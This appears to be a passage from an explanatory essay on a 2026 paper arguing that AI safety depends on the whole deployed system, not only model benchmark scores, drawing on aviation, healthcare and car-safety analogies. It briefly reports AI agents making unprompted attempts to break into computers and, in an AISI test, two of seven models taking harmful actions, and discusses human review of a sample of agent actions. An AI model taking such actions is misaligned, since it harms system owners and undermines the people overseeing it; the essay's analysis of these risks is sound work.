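Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that evaluators put too much weight on the model. Their title adapts Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, replacing speed with AUC, a common measure of how accurately a model classifies things. They argue that safety belongs to the whole system in use, including the people who operate it, the organisation that deploys it and the incentives they face. In their view, good results on model benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

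Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, pilots didn't know about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. In another example, a healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on healthcare than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how accurately it predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

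Cars are also part of a larger system, yet component tests of crashworthiness have worked fairly well. Once two cars collide, how well a cabin protects people depends little on who was at fault or how the driver behaved beforehand. Anti-lock brakes fit the argument of Kroll and colleagues better, because the brakes' benefit depended on how ordinary drivers used the pedal and the steering wheel. A model's score is likewise more informative when the outcome depends less on its users. An agent's unprompted attempt to break into a computer may depend mostly on the model and its instructions, while the harm bad medical advice does to a patient depends heavily on the doctor who reads it.

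People who design the surrounding system also need to know how the model behaves. A company whose staff review one in twenty of an agent's actions would want to know whether the agent attempts something harmful once a year or once an hour.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from how real systems fail. AISI's July 2026 test partly supports their view, because open internet access, disabled filters and a faulty prompt all contributed to what the agents did. But only two of the seven models took harmful actions, and the other five took none in a total of 44 runs. This suggests that the choice of model also mattered, although the runs weren't independent.
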